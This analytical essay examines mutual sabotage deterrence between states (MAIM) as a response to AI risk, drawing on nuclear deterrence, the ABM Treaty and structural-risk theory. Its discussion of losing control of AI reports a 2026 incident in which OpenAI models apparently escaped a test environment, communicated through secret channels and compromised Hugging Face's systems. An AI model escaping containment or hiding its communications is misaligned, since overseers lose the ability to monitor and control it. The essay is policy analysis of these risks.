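# Mutual Sabotage Deterrence Between States as a Remedy for AI Risk and a Source of Instability

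## Deterrence, prevention and the three kinds of AI risk

Mutual sabotage deterrence is a standoff in which each state restrains its most dangerous AI projects because its rivals threaten to disable them. Its best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025. The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which any attacker expects devastating retaliation. Supporters and critics debate the idea in the terms of Cold War nuclear strategy.

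### Denial and punishment

*Understanding Deterrence* (Mazarr 2018), a survey of the field for the RAND Corporation, defines deterrence as discouraging someone, in world politics usually a state, from taking an unwanted action. It distinguishes deterrence from "compellence", which means forcing an actor to do something. A government practises deterrence when it threatens sanctions if its neighbour tests a bomb, and compellence when it imposes sanctions until the neighbour dismantles its bombs.

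Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment does so by threatening harm in response. In the nuclear case, a network of interceptors able to shoot down incoming missiles would be denial, because an attacker could no longer count on hitting its targets. A threat to destroy the attacker's cities in return is punishment, because the attacker would regret launching even if its first attack succeeded completely.

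Mazarr reports that most of the classic studies rate denial as more reliable than punishment. Troops in an invader's path show that the defender values the ground. Punishment depends on a decision the defender has yet to make, and an aggressor may guess that the defender will not go through with it. Thomas Schelling, one of the main theorists of Cold War strategy, noted that a state would rather not carry out some threats, and that deterrence weakens once the opponent believes it won't. But Glenn Snyder, another early theorist, pointed out in 1959 that when denial rests on a thin local defence, the enemy can see how thin it is, whereas the threat of retaliation does not depend on local strength. In practice states mix the two. Snyder thought that US forces in Europe could not stop a full Soviet attack but still had real deterrent value, because they ruled out a quick and easy victory and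 made American escalation more likely.

Whichever method a state chooses, the threat works only by influencing what the other government believes. Mazarr draws three conditions for success from a large body of research. The potential aggressor must not be too strongly motivated, the defender must be clear about what it forbids and how it will respond, and the aggressor must believe that the defender has both the capability and the will to act. Japan in 1941 failed the first condition: its leaders thought the country faced ruin unless they fought, and convinced themselves that they could win. The United States failed the second before the Korean War in 1950 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 by leaving its intentions vague enough for a motivated aggressor to hope that it would not act.

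A red line is the act that a state says will trigger its threatened response. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, expands Mazarr's conditions into a checklist of seven. It adds that the deterring state must be able to monitor the red line, and that the rival must have no way of doing the unwanted thing without crossing it. A further requirement comes from Schelling, who held that the suffering a state threatens must appear to depend on the target's behaviour. If a government expects to be hurt whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to hold back.

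### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

Deterrence leaves the choice with the opponent, whereas a state that attacks first has given up on persuasion. Its attack may be preventive, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, or pre-emptive, made because it believes the rival is about to attack. People often confuse the two.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme, is a nuclear example of prevention. Its purpose was to slow a programme that might have made Iran more dangerous in future years, not to stop an imminent nuclear attack, since Iran had no nuclear weapon. No state has ever used nuclear weapons pre-emptively, so an example of that has to be hypothetical. A government's intelligence officers report that a rival is preparing to launch its missiles within the hour, and the government fires nuclear weapons at the silos while the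 missiles are still inside.

Pre-emption requires evidence that an attack is imminent, whereas prevention requires only a forecast about the balance of power, which a frightened government can nearly always produce. Prevention has accordingly been less accepted in law and custom. When the Bush administration claimed the option of preventive attack in its 2002 National Security Strategy, some critics saw a reckless break with established doctrine, while defenders presented it as an update of the old principle of pre-emptive self-defence. *Hitting First*, a book on preventive attack strategies, starts from this dispute.

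### Why strategists regard MAD as stable

The argument that a threat of mutual annihilation creates stability depends on states being able to recognise an attack, identify the attacker, and keep enough forces to retaliate.

Nobody could mistake hundreds of nuclear warheads for an accident or ordinary peacetime rivalry, so the red line is clear. During the Cold War, there was also little doubt about who would have sent them, because two alliances faced each other and very few states owned long-range missiles. Freedman (2021), in *Introduction—The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, contrasts this with the "grey area" between peace and serious fighting, where states use proxies, information campaigns and cyber-operations. There a victim may be unable to tell who attacked it. Deterrence by denial can still work in such cases, because a system can be resilient against any attacker,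 but deterrence by punishment depends on identifying who was responsible.

A state has a second-strike capability if its forces can survive an attack and still retaliate. McNamara (1967), then US Secretary of Defense, gave the official American account of why such forces matter in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech. He defined "assured destruction" as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor even after absorbing a surprise first strike. He used "first-strike capability" to mean the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces by attacking first, not just the ability to shoot first, which any nuclear state has. He said that neither superpower had a first-strike capability in this sense and that the United States would never allow the Soviet Union to get one.

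According to McNamara, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers in protected underground sites, another 656 launchers on 41 submarines, most of them hidden at sea at any moment, and about 600 long-range bombers, some 40 percent of them on high alert. The alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons. McNamara estimated that 400 would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. A surprise attack would therefore have had to eliminate more than four-fifths of the alert weapons, including those on submarines, before the retaliation fell below that level. A Soviet leader who expected to lose a third of the population either way gained nothing by striking first. An American leader also had no need to fire on the first ambiguous warning, because enough weapons would survive an attack to retaliate later.

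This reasoning reverses if the weapons cannot survive a first strike. A state that expects to lose its weapons in the first salvo has a motive to use them early, and its rival, knowing this, has a motive to strike even earlier. Strategists therefore pay close attention to anything that might expose hidden forces. According to Freedman, command systems have been a growing worry since the 1970s, because an attack that killed the leadership might leave an intact arsenal with nobody to order its use. Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, considers whether advanced AI could find submarines from tiny disturbances in the water and so remove a pillar of MAD. He expects that AI would also help the hiding side, through better decoys and forged sensor data, and that neither side would keep a decisive lead for long.

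It is harder to say how far the Cold War confirms the theory. The superpowers never fought a nuclear war, but peace alone does not prove that a threat prevented war, because, as Mazarr observes, most states with a military advantage over a neighbour never attack it. The claim about stability is better read as a claim that neither side has an incentive to strike first under these conditions.

### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

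American strategists came to see missile defence as destabilising, because peace between the superpowers depended on the threat of punishment, and a good enough defence would remove that threat. They came to this view even though missile defence looks harmless and works by denial, the kind of deterrence favoured in the classic studies.

The danger comes from combining missile defences with a first strike. No defence was likely to stop an entire undamaged arsenal, but a state could attack first, destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground, and rely on its interceptors to stop the few launched in retaliation. The other side would foresee this and build more missiles. McNamara tried to explain the problem to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at their summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967; the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". That September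 McNamara made the argument in public, in the speech that announced an American deployment of anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs). If the United States built a heavy system across the whole country, he said, the Soviets would have a strong motive to add enough offensive weapons to cancel the advantage (University of Toronto, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*). He called this the nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon".

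The two governments dealt with it in the ABM Treaty, which they signed in Moscow on May 26, 1972. Each promised not to defend its national territory against strategic missiles. Each could keep two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not be joined into a wider defence. The parties also gave up sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems, and agreed to place any new early-warning radars on their borders, facing outward. According to the official commentary in FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, the purpose was for each country to remain vulnerable to the other's retaliatory missiles.

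The two states also needed verification, meaning agreed ways for each to check what the other was doing. The treaty relied on "national technical means" such as satellites, and both sides undertook not to interfere with these or deliberately conceal things from them. The limits of satellite observation also limited what the treaty could ban. Neither country could inspect work inside the other's laboratories, so, as the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* explains, the two governments understood the ban on developing and testing mobile and space-based systems to apply only once work moved from the laboratory to field testing.

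In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union halved the treaty's allowance to one missile-defence site each. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow. The United States activated a site in North Dakota in October 1975 and shut it within months as poor value for money. The treaty lasted until June 2002, when the United States withdrew. President George W. Bush had argued that Washington and Moscow no longer needed to base their relationship on the ability to destroy each other, and that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue states". He was denying that the situation McNamara described still existed, more than refuting McNamara's argument.

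### The security dilemma

Missile defence is an example of what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. The second state responds, the first sees the response as a threat, and both may end up worse off even though they wanted only protection.

McNamara recognised the pattern in Soviet behaviour. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he read the new Soviet missiles in hardened, dispersed silos as a sign that Moscow feared an American first strike, and he advised planners to take the interaction into account. The US military chiefs cited early and equally uncertain intelligence on a Soviet installation known as the Tallinn system as proof of hostile intent and as a reason to build the full Nike-X missile defence. According to the Office of the Historian at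 the State Department, analysts later concluded that Tallinn was weak and posed no major threat to America's ability to retaliate.

Deterrence can suffer from this problem too. Mazarr, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, warns that forces deployed to deter can persuade a rival that an attack is coming, and so make war seem more necessary to it. Making a threat clear helps it deter, but may also provoke the rival. Mazarr recommends combining threats with reassurance, so that the rival has reason to believe it will be safe if it holds back. That seems right, but the reassurance must also be believable, and a state that fears attack is hard to convince.

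### Accident, misuse and structure

Early discussions of AI risk omitted this sort of harm, which nobody intends. Analysts tended to sort the dangers into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that these two categories left out a good deal, and proposed adding a structural perspective.

- **Accident risk** is harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. A self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. The remedy is mostly technical: engineers make systems more robust, so that unfamiliar conditions do not cause catastrophic failure, and more interpretable, so that people have some insight into how they work.
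- **Misuse risk** is harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they act with malice. Someone circulates a faked video of a politician to disrupt an election. Here the remedy is to change what the wrongdoer can get or wants to do, for instance by reviewing research before publication, restricting access to dangerous technology or punishing offenders.
- **Structural risk** is danger that comes from the incentives and situation actors face. AI improves the tracking of missile submarines, say, until a government fears for its second-strike forces and escalates in a crisis before it can lose them. The AI has worked as its makers intended and nobody has abused it. What needs to change is the situation, through rules and institutions that bind the competitors together.

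Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the railways of 1914. On one prominent though disputed reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped spread a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. They see the same kind of pressure in computer networks. If AI strengthens cyber attack more than cyber defence, states will have still more reason to break into each other's systems early, a version of the security dilemma that scholars call the "cybersecurity dilemma". They test whether a risk is structural by asking whether the danger would remain much the same if any single person or organisation behaved better.

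The categories overlap, so the test does not always place an incident clearly in one of them. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, early commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The apparent accident therefore had structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the label could be reserved for risks in which structural causes are especially important, but notes that the category would then have vague boundaries. The division is more useful for choosing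 remedies than for classifying incidents. In the Uber case, it shows that better sensors would not have helped, because the emergency brake was off.

Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change such incentives for everyone at once. No comparable authority exists between countries, so the competitors have to make the rules themselves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say this requires a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor them, and the political means to punish anyone who crosses them. They cite the ABM Treaty as one case in which rival states held off the destabilising effects of a new technology, at least for a while.

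## The 2025 proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a policy paper released in March 2025. MAIM is the paper's approach to deterrence. The rest of the paper covers keeping AI chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and national competitiveness in fields such as chip manufacturing and military AI. The paper uses "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including weapons research and AI research.

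Hendrycks gave two reasons for the timing in a podcast interview that month (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, 2025). A new generation of "reasoning" models was improving fast in software engineering and the sciences, and China had closed much of the gap with the United States. An earlier strategy, in which the United States would outpace its rivals and then dictate terms, depended on a lead that no longer looked safe.

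### The argument

The case for MAIM comes down to four premises:

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence would threaten the survival of every rival.
2. A state that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger every state, including its own allies.
3. Rivals are able to disable a project that is heading for superintelligence.
4. A state that expects sabotage will hold back from such a project.

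If all four hold, no state will make a bid for dominance, meaning an AI project that could give it lasting power over all its rivals.

The first two premises form a dilemma. *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, published by the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, explains that a state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it or loses control, and endangers its rivals either way. Governments therefore need not agree on whether anyone could control such a system to see a rival's project as a threat. The first premise still applies if a government dismisses talk of runaway AI, and the second still applies if it trusts its rival's intentions.

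Hendrycks's example of the first danger is a superintelligence that designs a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike, so that mutual assured destruction (MAD) no longer protects anyone from the superintelligence's owner. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) emphasises speed more than any one weapon, arguing that a state that alone had superhuman scientists could keep inventing and fielding new weapons faster than its rivals could. It adds that promises of peaceful use would not help, since an American one would not reassure Russia. When Hendrycks announced the proposal on the forum LessWrong in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), he conceded that complete power over the world probably requires undermining MAD, which he called "a high bar".

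*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a lead of a few months could matter so much because of intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks imagines a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly has 100,000 artificial ones, each working at 100 times human speed. A state that began intelligence recursion might leave its rivals far behind or lose control of the process, so the paper proposes recursion as the main red line.

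The proposal's third premise rests on the physical facts of AI development. The most advanced systems need data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and the chips come through a fragile supply chain.

These three premises give a rival the motive and the means for sabotage, but a state might expect sabotage and race anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this could happen. They argue that threatening to sabotage projects that use the riskiest methods still encourages a determined racer to choose safer methods, makes it divert resources from research to protection, and exposes its intentions. They do not believe that a state that foresaw sabotage would still race at all costs. The fourth premise depends on this prediction about how governments will weigh an unfamiliar danger.

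### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is an ordered list of hostile steps, from spying to open war. The one in *Superintelligence Strategy* begins with espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building without damaging anything. The second rung is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) so that the finished system performs poorly. Stuxnet is the obvious precedent. If covert methods fail, a state can turn to overt cyberattacks that disable a data centre or the power and cooling it depends on. The fourth rung is physical attacks on data centres. On the last rung, the state threatens or attacks its rival's assets outside AI.

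Hendrycks hopes that states will avoid the most severe forms of sabotage. He told Frazier and colleagues that physical strikes would be extremely escalatory and "pretty needless", because a state could cut off a data centre's electricity instead.

Each step should also serve as a signal to the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja say that where other communication has failed, early acts of sabotage show the rival that it has crossed a line. Covert sabotage may not work as a signal, because an engineer whose training run goes badly will look for a bug first, and a government that mistakes sabotage for bad luck learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate. To send the message, the saboteur has to act openly enough to be noticed or admit privately what it did, and either course gives up some of the advantages of secrecy.

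### Keeping the standoff stable

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states should work to keep the standoff stable. It proposes that they describe their escalation ladders to one another in advance, so that each government knows which projects would provoke sabotage and how severe it might become. It also recommends that states develop better cyberattacks, arguing that a government with precise digital tools has less need to use missiles.

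The advice to build data centres far from cities follows from the same concern. If a data centre shares a power station with a city, an attack on the station would also cut off power to homes and hospitals. Hendrycks wants to keep mutual assured AI malfunction from becoming "mutually assured human destruction", and he compares the advice to "city avoidance", the Cold War idea of aiming nuclear weapons at military bases and sparing the population.

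The proposal also makes a harder request, that states not fortify their AI projects against each other. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks favours security that can keep out terrorists and stop disloyal employees, and puts much less weight on security that could keep out a superpower. His reasons are partly practical. Many researchers at American companies come from rival nations or have family there, others would fail to get a security clearance, and the cost of protecting everything would slow the companies down. He also thinks that superpower-proof secrecy would make the standoff less stable, because a state that cannot see or reach a rival's project cannot deter that rival by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals might regard heavy hardening as a drastic escalation in itself.

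The reasoning behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) resembles that behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which both superpowers agreed to remain vulnerable. The treaty left their populations exposed but let each side protect its retaliatory weapons as well as it could. MAIM would expose AI projects rather than populations, and those projects are the assets that governments and companies most want to protect.

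The right level of security may also be hard to find. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which describes a scenario much like MAIM under the name "Threat of Sabotage", notes that security must be strong enough to keep AI from non-state groups but weak enough for foreign states to watch and interfere. Watching and interfering are probably easy while the most advanced AI needs many thousands of specialised chips. If developers came to need far fewer, both could become too difficult to sustain the standoff.

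The remaining measures require rivals to cooperate. States could open their data centres to inspection, and Hendrycks suggests that they use the threat of sabotage to press each other to agree. They could also install joint off-switches that would let more than one government halt a project. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent for states giving up some secrecy to reassure each other. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a minimal MAIM needs no new treaty, while the more stable versions include verification and enforcement. A government could start spying and preparing cyberattacks on its own immediately, but it would have to negotiate the measures that would reassure its rival, probably over years.

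### How the standoff would end

MAIM is intended as a temporary measure. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold off destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. The conclusion of *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a period in which ordinary uses of AI make countries richer and relations between the powers improve. Under those conditions, states could allow a slow intelligence recursion leading to superintelligence, with international supervision, little tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits.

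Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that a shared project would come "much later on". Until then, the powers would keep competing in other fields; he mentions robotics, AI chips and drones.

A state that expects a share of superintelligence later has more reason to hold back now than one that expects its rivals to stall it for ever. Mazarr's advice to combine threats with reassurance applies here, but MAIM's reassurance is mostly a hope about the distant future. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence itself leads towards cooperation. No wary government would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop cheating, and the spying, inspections and sabotage of a MAIM standoff provide one.

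### A forecast and a policy

The case for MAIM mixes a descriptive claim with a prescriptive one. The descriptive claim is that states already restrain each other in this way, or soon will, whatever anyone recommends. The prescriptive claim is that they should maintain and improve this standoff.

In the summary of the March paper, the authors lean towards describing the present, writing that "we are already approaching" a dynamic similar to MAD, in which no power dares to grab a strategic monopoly. Their TIME article for the general public, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, is more guarded, saying that if one nation were on the cusp of superintelligence, its rivals "might turn to threatening sabotage rather than cede power". Later in March, Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing "where the world might be at later". He did not claim that China was discussing anything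 of the kind, but he expected decision-makers to reach this way of thinking as AI advanced and more of them began to take superintelligence seriously.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center's advocacy arm, said that policymakers "must put this strategy into action". Governments don't need urging to do what they will do anyway, so the policy must add something to the forecast of what they will do. The LessWrong moderator who promoted Hendrycks's post praised the paper's candour, but found it irritating that the paper kept presenting what its authors wanted as inevitable while also arguing that it was a good idea, as if trying to produce a self-fulfilling prophecy.

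Some evidence counts against the descriptive claim, at least as an account of 2025. A reader of the Center's newsletter passed on the writer Robert Wright's argument that, if the usual projections of AI progress were right, a rational adversary of the United States should already have been sabotaging American projects. The reader saw no sign of such sabotage and wondered whether rivals preferred to let the Americans do the work and then steal the results. Successful covert sabotage would leave few public signs, and a threat that works never has to be carried out. But no state had publicly declared such a threat either, and a threat can deter only states that have heard of it or inferred it.

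Hendrycks and Khoja later distinguished the two claims more clearly. They argue that a race to superintelligence leads by default to "unstructured preemption", in which frightened states attack rival projects based on poor information. They present MAIM as the managed alternative, with escalation ladders, red lines and verification. They use this distinction to answer critics who blame MAIM for the danger of escalation, arguing that the race itself creates that danger and that MAIM reduces it.

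The reply succeeds only if the descriptive claim is true. If governments would attack each other's AI projects anyway, rules for doing so are an improvement. If most governments would never have considered it, a campaign to make them announce threats and build better cyberweapons creates a new danger. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the forecast by pointing out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on rivals and prepare attacks, because that is already their job. This makes preparation likely, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a president would order an attack.

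The April 2025 revision of "Superintelligence Strategy" also changed a central sentence of the summary. In the March version, states seeking to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the revision, such states "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The new sentence describes deterrence rather than prevention, and it covers fewer targets, since many projects compete with a rival's without threatening anyone's survival.

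The revision brings the sentence into line with the rest of the argument and does not signal a change of mind. The March summary already called MAIM a "potentially stable deterrence regime", and the TIME article already referred to threats. Still, the deterrent version includes the preventive one, because a state whose threat of sabotage is defied must either carry out the attack or lose its credibility.

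### How MAIM differs from MAD

Hendrycks says that he chose the acronym largely to allude to MAD. He had in mind a broader range of shared vulnerabilities. For example, he believes that China could take down American power grids but refrains because the United States would probably do the same in return.

Under MAD, a state is free to build weapons and faces retaliation only if it uses them, whereas under MAIM, building the AI is enough to bring a response. Critics who noticed this difference asked how a state could rely on retaliation in cyberspace, where a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that the objection applies the wrong standard because MAIM relies on pre-emption, in which a state disrupts a rival's project when it sees an imminent threat, without waiting for the rival to attack. They added that MAIM does not depend on attribution,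 because the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project even if no one could identify the saboteur.

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a good point about attribution, because a threat to ruin a rival's AI project is deterrence by denial. The point doesn't extend to the top rung of the escalation ladder, because a threat against the rival's other assets is deterrence by punishment.

The word "pre-emption" is more doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but those efforts, including Stuxnet, were preventive on the usual definitions. Sabotage of an AI project would be pre-emptive only if approaching superintelligence itself counted as an attack. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war",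 and that sabotage is therefore self-defence. They admit that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect opinion to change, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Until it does, a state that sabotages a foreign data centre will have to justify what most governments would regard as a preventive attack.

Sabotage is also less assured than retaliation is under MAD. A LessWrong reader pointed out that a nuclear attacker can be certain of retaliation, but a state that starts an AI project cannot be certain of sabotage, because its cyber defences may have improved or it may need fewer data centres than its rivals think. The reader interpreted the paper's maintenance measures as an attempt to get as close to assurance as possible.

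Hendrycks and Khoja consider comparisons with MAD unhelpful, and add that MAD has survived considerable strain on its assumptions. They are entitled to set the comparison aside, but then they cannot cite the long nuclear peace as evidence that MAIM would be stable, and they have to base their argument on what is particular to AI.

### Alternatives the authors reject, and an earlier proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares its own "multipolar" strategy with three others: leaving AI developers alone, a moratorium, and a race for monopoly. The authors think a voluntary moratorium among states or companies would be unstable because any party could defect, and Hendrycks does not expect companies under competitive pressure to stop voluntarily. MAIM relies instead on the threat of sabotage.

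The race for monopoly would be an "AI Manhattan Project", named after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The US government would gather the best researchers and a huge number of chips to reach superintelligence first. Hendrycks doubts that any government could keep this secret, because satellites would spot the data centre and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. He expects that rivals would then sabotage the project. His objection relies on the same reasoning as MAIM, so anyone who doubts that rivals would act has less reason to accept it.

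MAIM is intended to avoid preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start such a war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. MAIM gives that state the option of attacking only the AI project, with less destructive weapons. This option is clearly different from preventive war at the lowest levels of escalation, but the difference disappears at the highest.

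Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had already raised the idea of attacking data centres in a 2023 article for TIME. He called for an international agreement to stop frontier AI development, and wrote that if a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Many people ridiculed the suggestion. In the discussion on LessWrong two years later, one participant recalled hearing that it was among the worst things anyone had done for AI policy. Another, who worked in Washington, could not see why, since American officials had long accepted that some cyberattacks could justify a military response.

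Yudkowsky began with a treaty whose members would accept the moratorium themselves, with force used to uphold it. MAIM begins with rivals who have agreed on nothing and are each acting for their own survival, though agreements may follow. It also permits most AI development and focuses on bids for dominance, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to stop all frontier work. Another commenter thought the two proposals were fairly close, but said that Yudkowsky had offered no series of lesser steps and little explanation of how states would reach an agreement or track the chips.

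Both proposals assume that, before AI becomes smarter than humans, AI progress will reach a level that outsiders can detect while they still have time to intervene. MIRI identifies this assumption in Yudkowsky's proposal.

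## Which AI risks the threat of sabotage is meant to reduce

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to address only some of the dangers from AI. MAIM is the deterrence part of their three-part strategy, and it addresses the risk that a rival state will make a bid for dominance or lose control of an AI in the attempt. The other two parts are nonproliferation, which is meant to keep chips and dangerous capabilities from terrorists, and competitiveness.

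The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has turned these parts into advice for the US government. It recommends more intelligence on foreign AI projects, offensive cyber capabilities, and stronger reporting requirements for AI developers to support deterrence. It recommends a licensing and notification regime for export-controlled chips to support nonproliferation, and suggests that the AI Safety Institute, then the government's centre for testing AI models, might concentrate on enforcing export controls. Its advice on competitiveness starts from the need to keep America's "edge in the AI race". That goal is in tension with deterrence, which tries to discourage racing. The two are compatible only if states can compete hard on ordinary AI without drifting towards the projects their rivals threaten to sabotage.

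| Risk | How the threat of sabotage might reduce it | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | States expect rivals to wreck a bid for dominance, so racing pays less | Ordinary competition; slow dependence on AI |
| Accident | States avoid intelligence recursion, where they are most likely to lose control | Carelessness short of recursion; accidents that delay only postpones |
| Misuse by a state | A bid for dominance fails before the state can use the AI | Rulers who use AI against their own people |
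| Misuse by terrorists | No claim; nonproliferation covers it | Models that are already public |

### Making a race less rewarding

The structural claim is that a state will not race for a prize if it expects its rivals to destroy the project first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a simple game, the prisoner's dilemma, to show why states might race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every kind of thinking.) In the game, each of two states values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 4, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and end up with 2, although both could have had 3.

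Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong. A race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, so they cut the value of a mutual race to 1. The winner might not gain lasting dominance, so they cut the value of racing alone to 3. They raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, because deterrence and cooperation would reduce the remaining risks. A state whose rival holds back now does best by holding back too. The numbers only rank the outcomes.

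The threat of sabotage would more directly reduce the value of racing alone. In the original game, a state prefers restraint once that value falls below 3, and a project that rivals will probably wreck could easily be worth less than that. But even with the final payoffs, a state that is sure its rival will race still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Sabotage gives that state the option of stopping the rival's project without starting its own.

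Writers disagree about whether the great powers are in such a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that they were not, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and developers published many leading models. If so, deterrence had less of a race to stop, and talk of a race could help start one. The columnist Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, describes a more competitive world in 2026. He quotes President Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI wins", and thinks that China's government, slightly behind, sees no way to slow down without losing. On his account, neither government yet acts as though the prospect of sabotage had made winning worthless.

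### Losing control slowly, deliberately or by accident

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that people can lose control of AI structurally, intentionally or by accident. The loss is structural when societies gradually hand decisions to automated systems until they can neither do without those systems nor overrule them. It is intentional when someone removes an AI's safeguards and sets it loose, and accidental when an intelligence recursion moves too fast for the people in charge to control. Threats of sabotage address only part of each risk.

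When a country gradually comes to depend on AI, there is no moment at which a rival could step in. Banks let AI approve loans, ministries let it draft budgets, and armies let it plan supplies. Each step is legal and saves money, and rival countries are taking the same steps. No government would attack a rival's data centre just because the rival's banks had become too reliant on AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include two gradual dangers in their list of five possible catastrophes. In one, competition leads people to transfer power bit by bit to AI systems that each do what their users want. In the other, AI causes one disruption after another until societies can no longer recover. The other three catastrophes are a takeover by AI with goals of its own, the misuse of obedient AI to dominate the world, and preventive war. MAIM addresses these three, though it may worsen the danger of war.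 It could slow the gradual dangers a little by holding back the most advanced systems, but the competitiveness part of the strategy encourages countries to use AI more widely.

Rival states can threaten a government that considers intentionally releasing a destructive AI, but they have much less leverage over a small group of extremists.

MAIM applies most directly to accidents, because its main red line is intelligence recursion. But developers can lose control of systems that are far from that line. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, communicated through secret channels and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) asks how anyone could have deterred the models beforehand. It is also hard to see how a foreign threat would have made OpenAI more careful, since the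 company was running an evaluation rather than seeking dominance.

### Whether delay prevents accidents

The argument that ending a race makes accidents less likely depends on what developers can do with more time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from Joe Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk, in which safety research raises the level of capability a developer can handle safely, while ordinary AI research raises the capability of its systems. If tests show that the next system will exceed the safe level, the developer has to stop. A developer in a race may feel unable to stop, which makes its tests much less useful.

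Faster AI development also leaves safety researchers less time to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Competition draws people and computing power away from safety work. A threat of sabotage that slowed everyone down would ease both problems.

One objection to delay is that safety research needs advanced AI, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. Researchers cannot be sure that what they learn from weak systems will hold for strong ones, and some developers plan to use AI to do safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that many protections are social. Legislatures need time to debate laws, and governments need time to negotiate treaties, however good the latest AI model is. This seems to be the stronger part of the case for delay, because it does not depend on how quickly researchers solve the technical problems.

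But the delay would probably be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect algorithms and chips to keep improving under MAIM, until developers no longer need huge data centres to go beyond today's most advanced systems.

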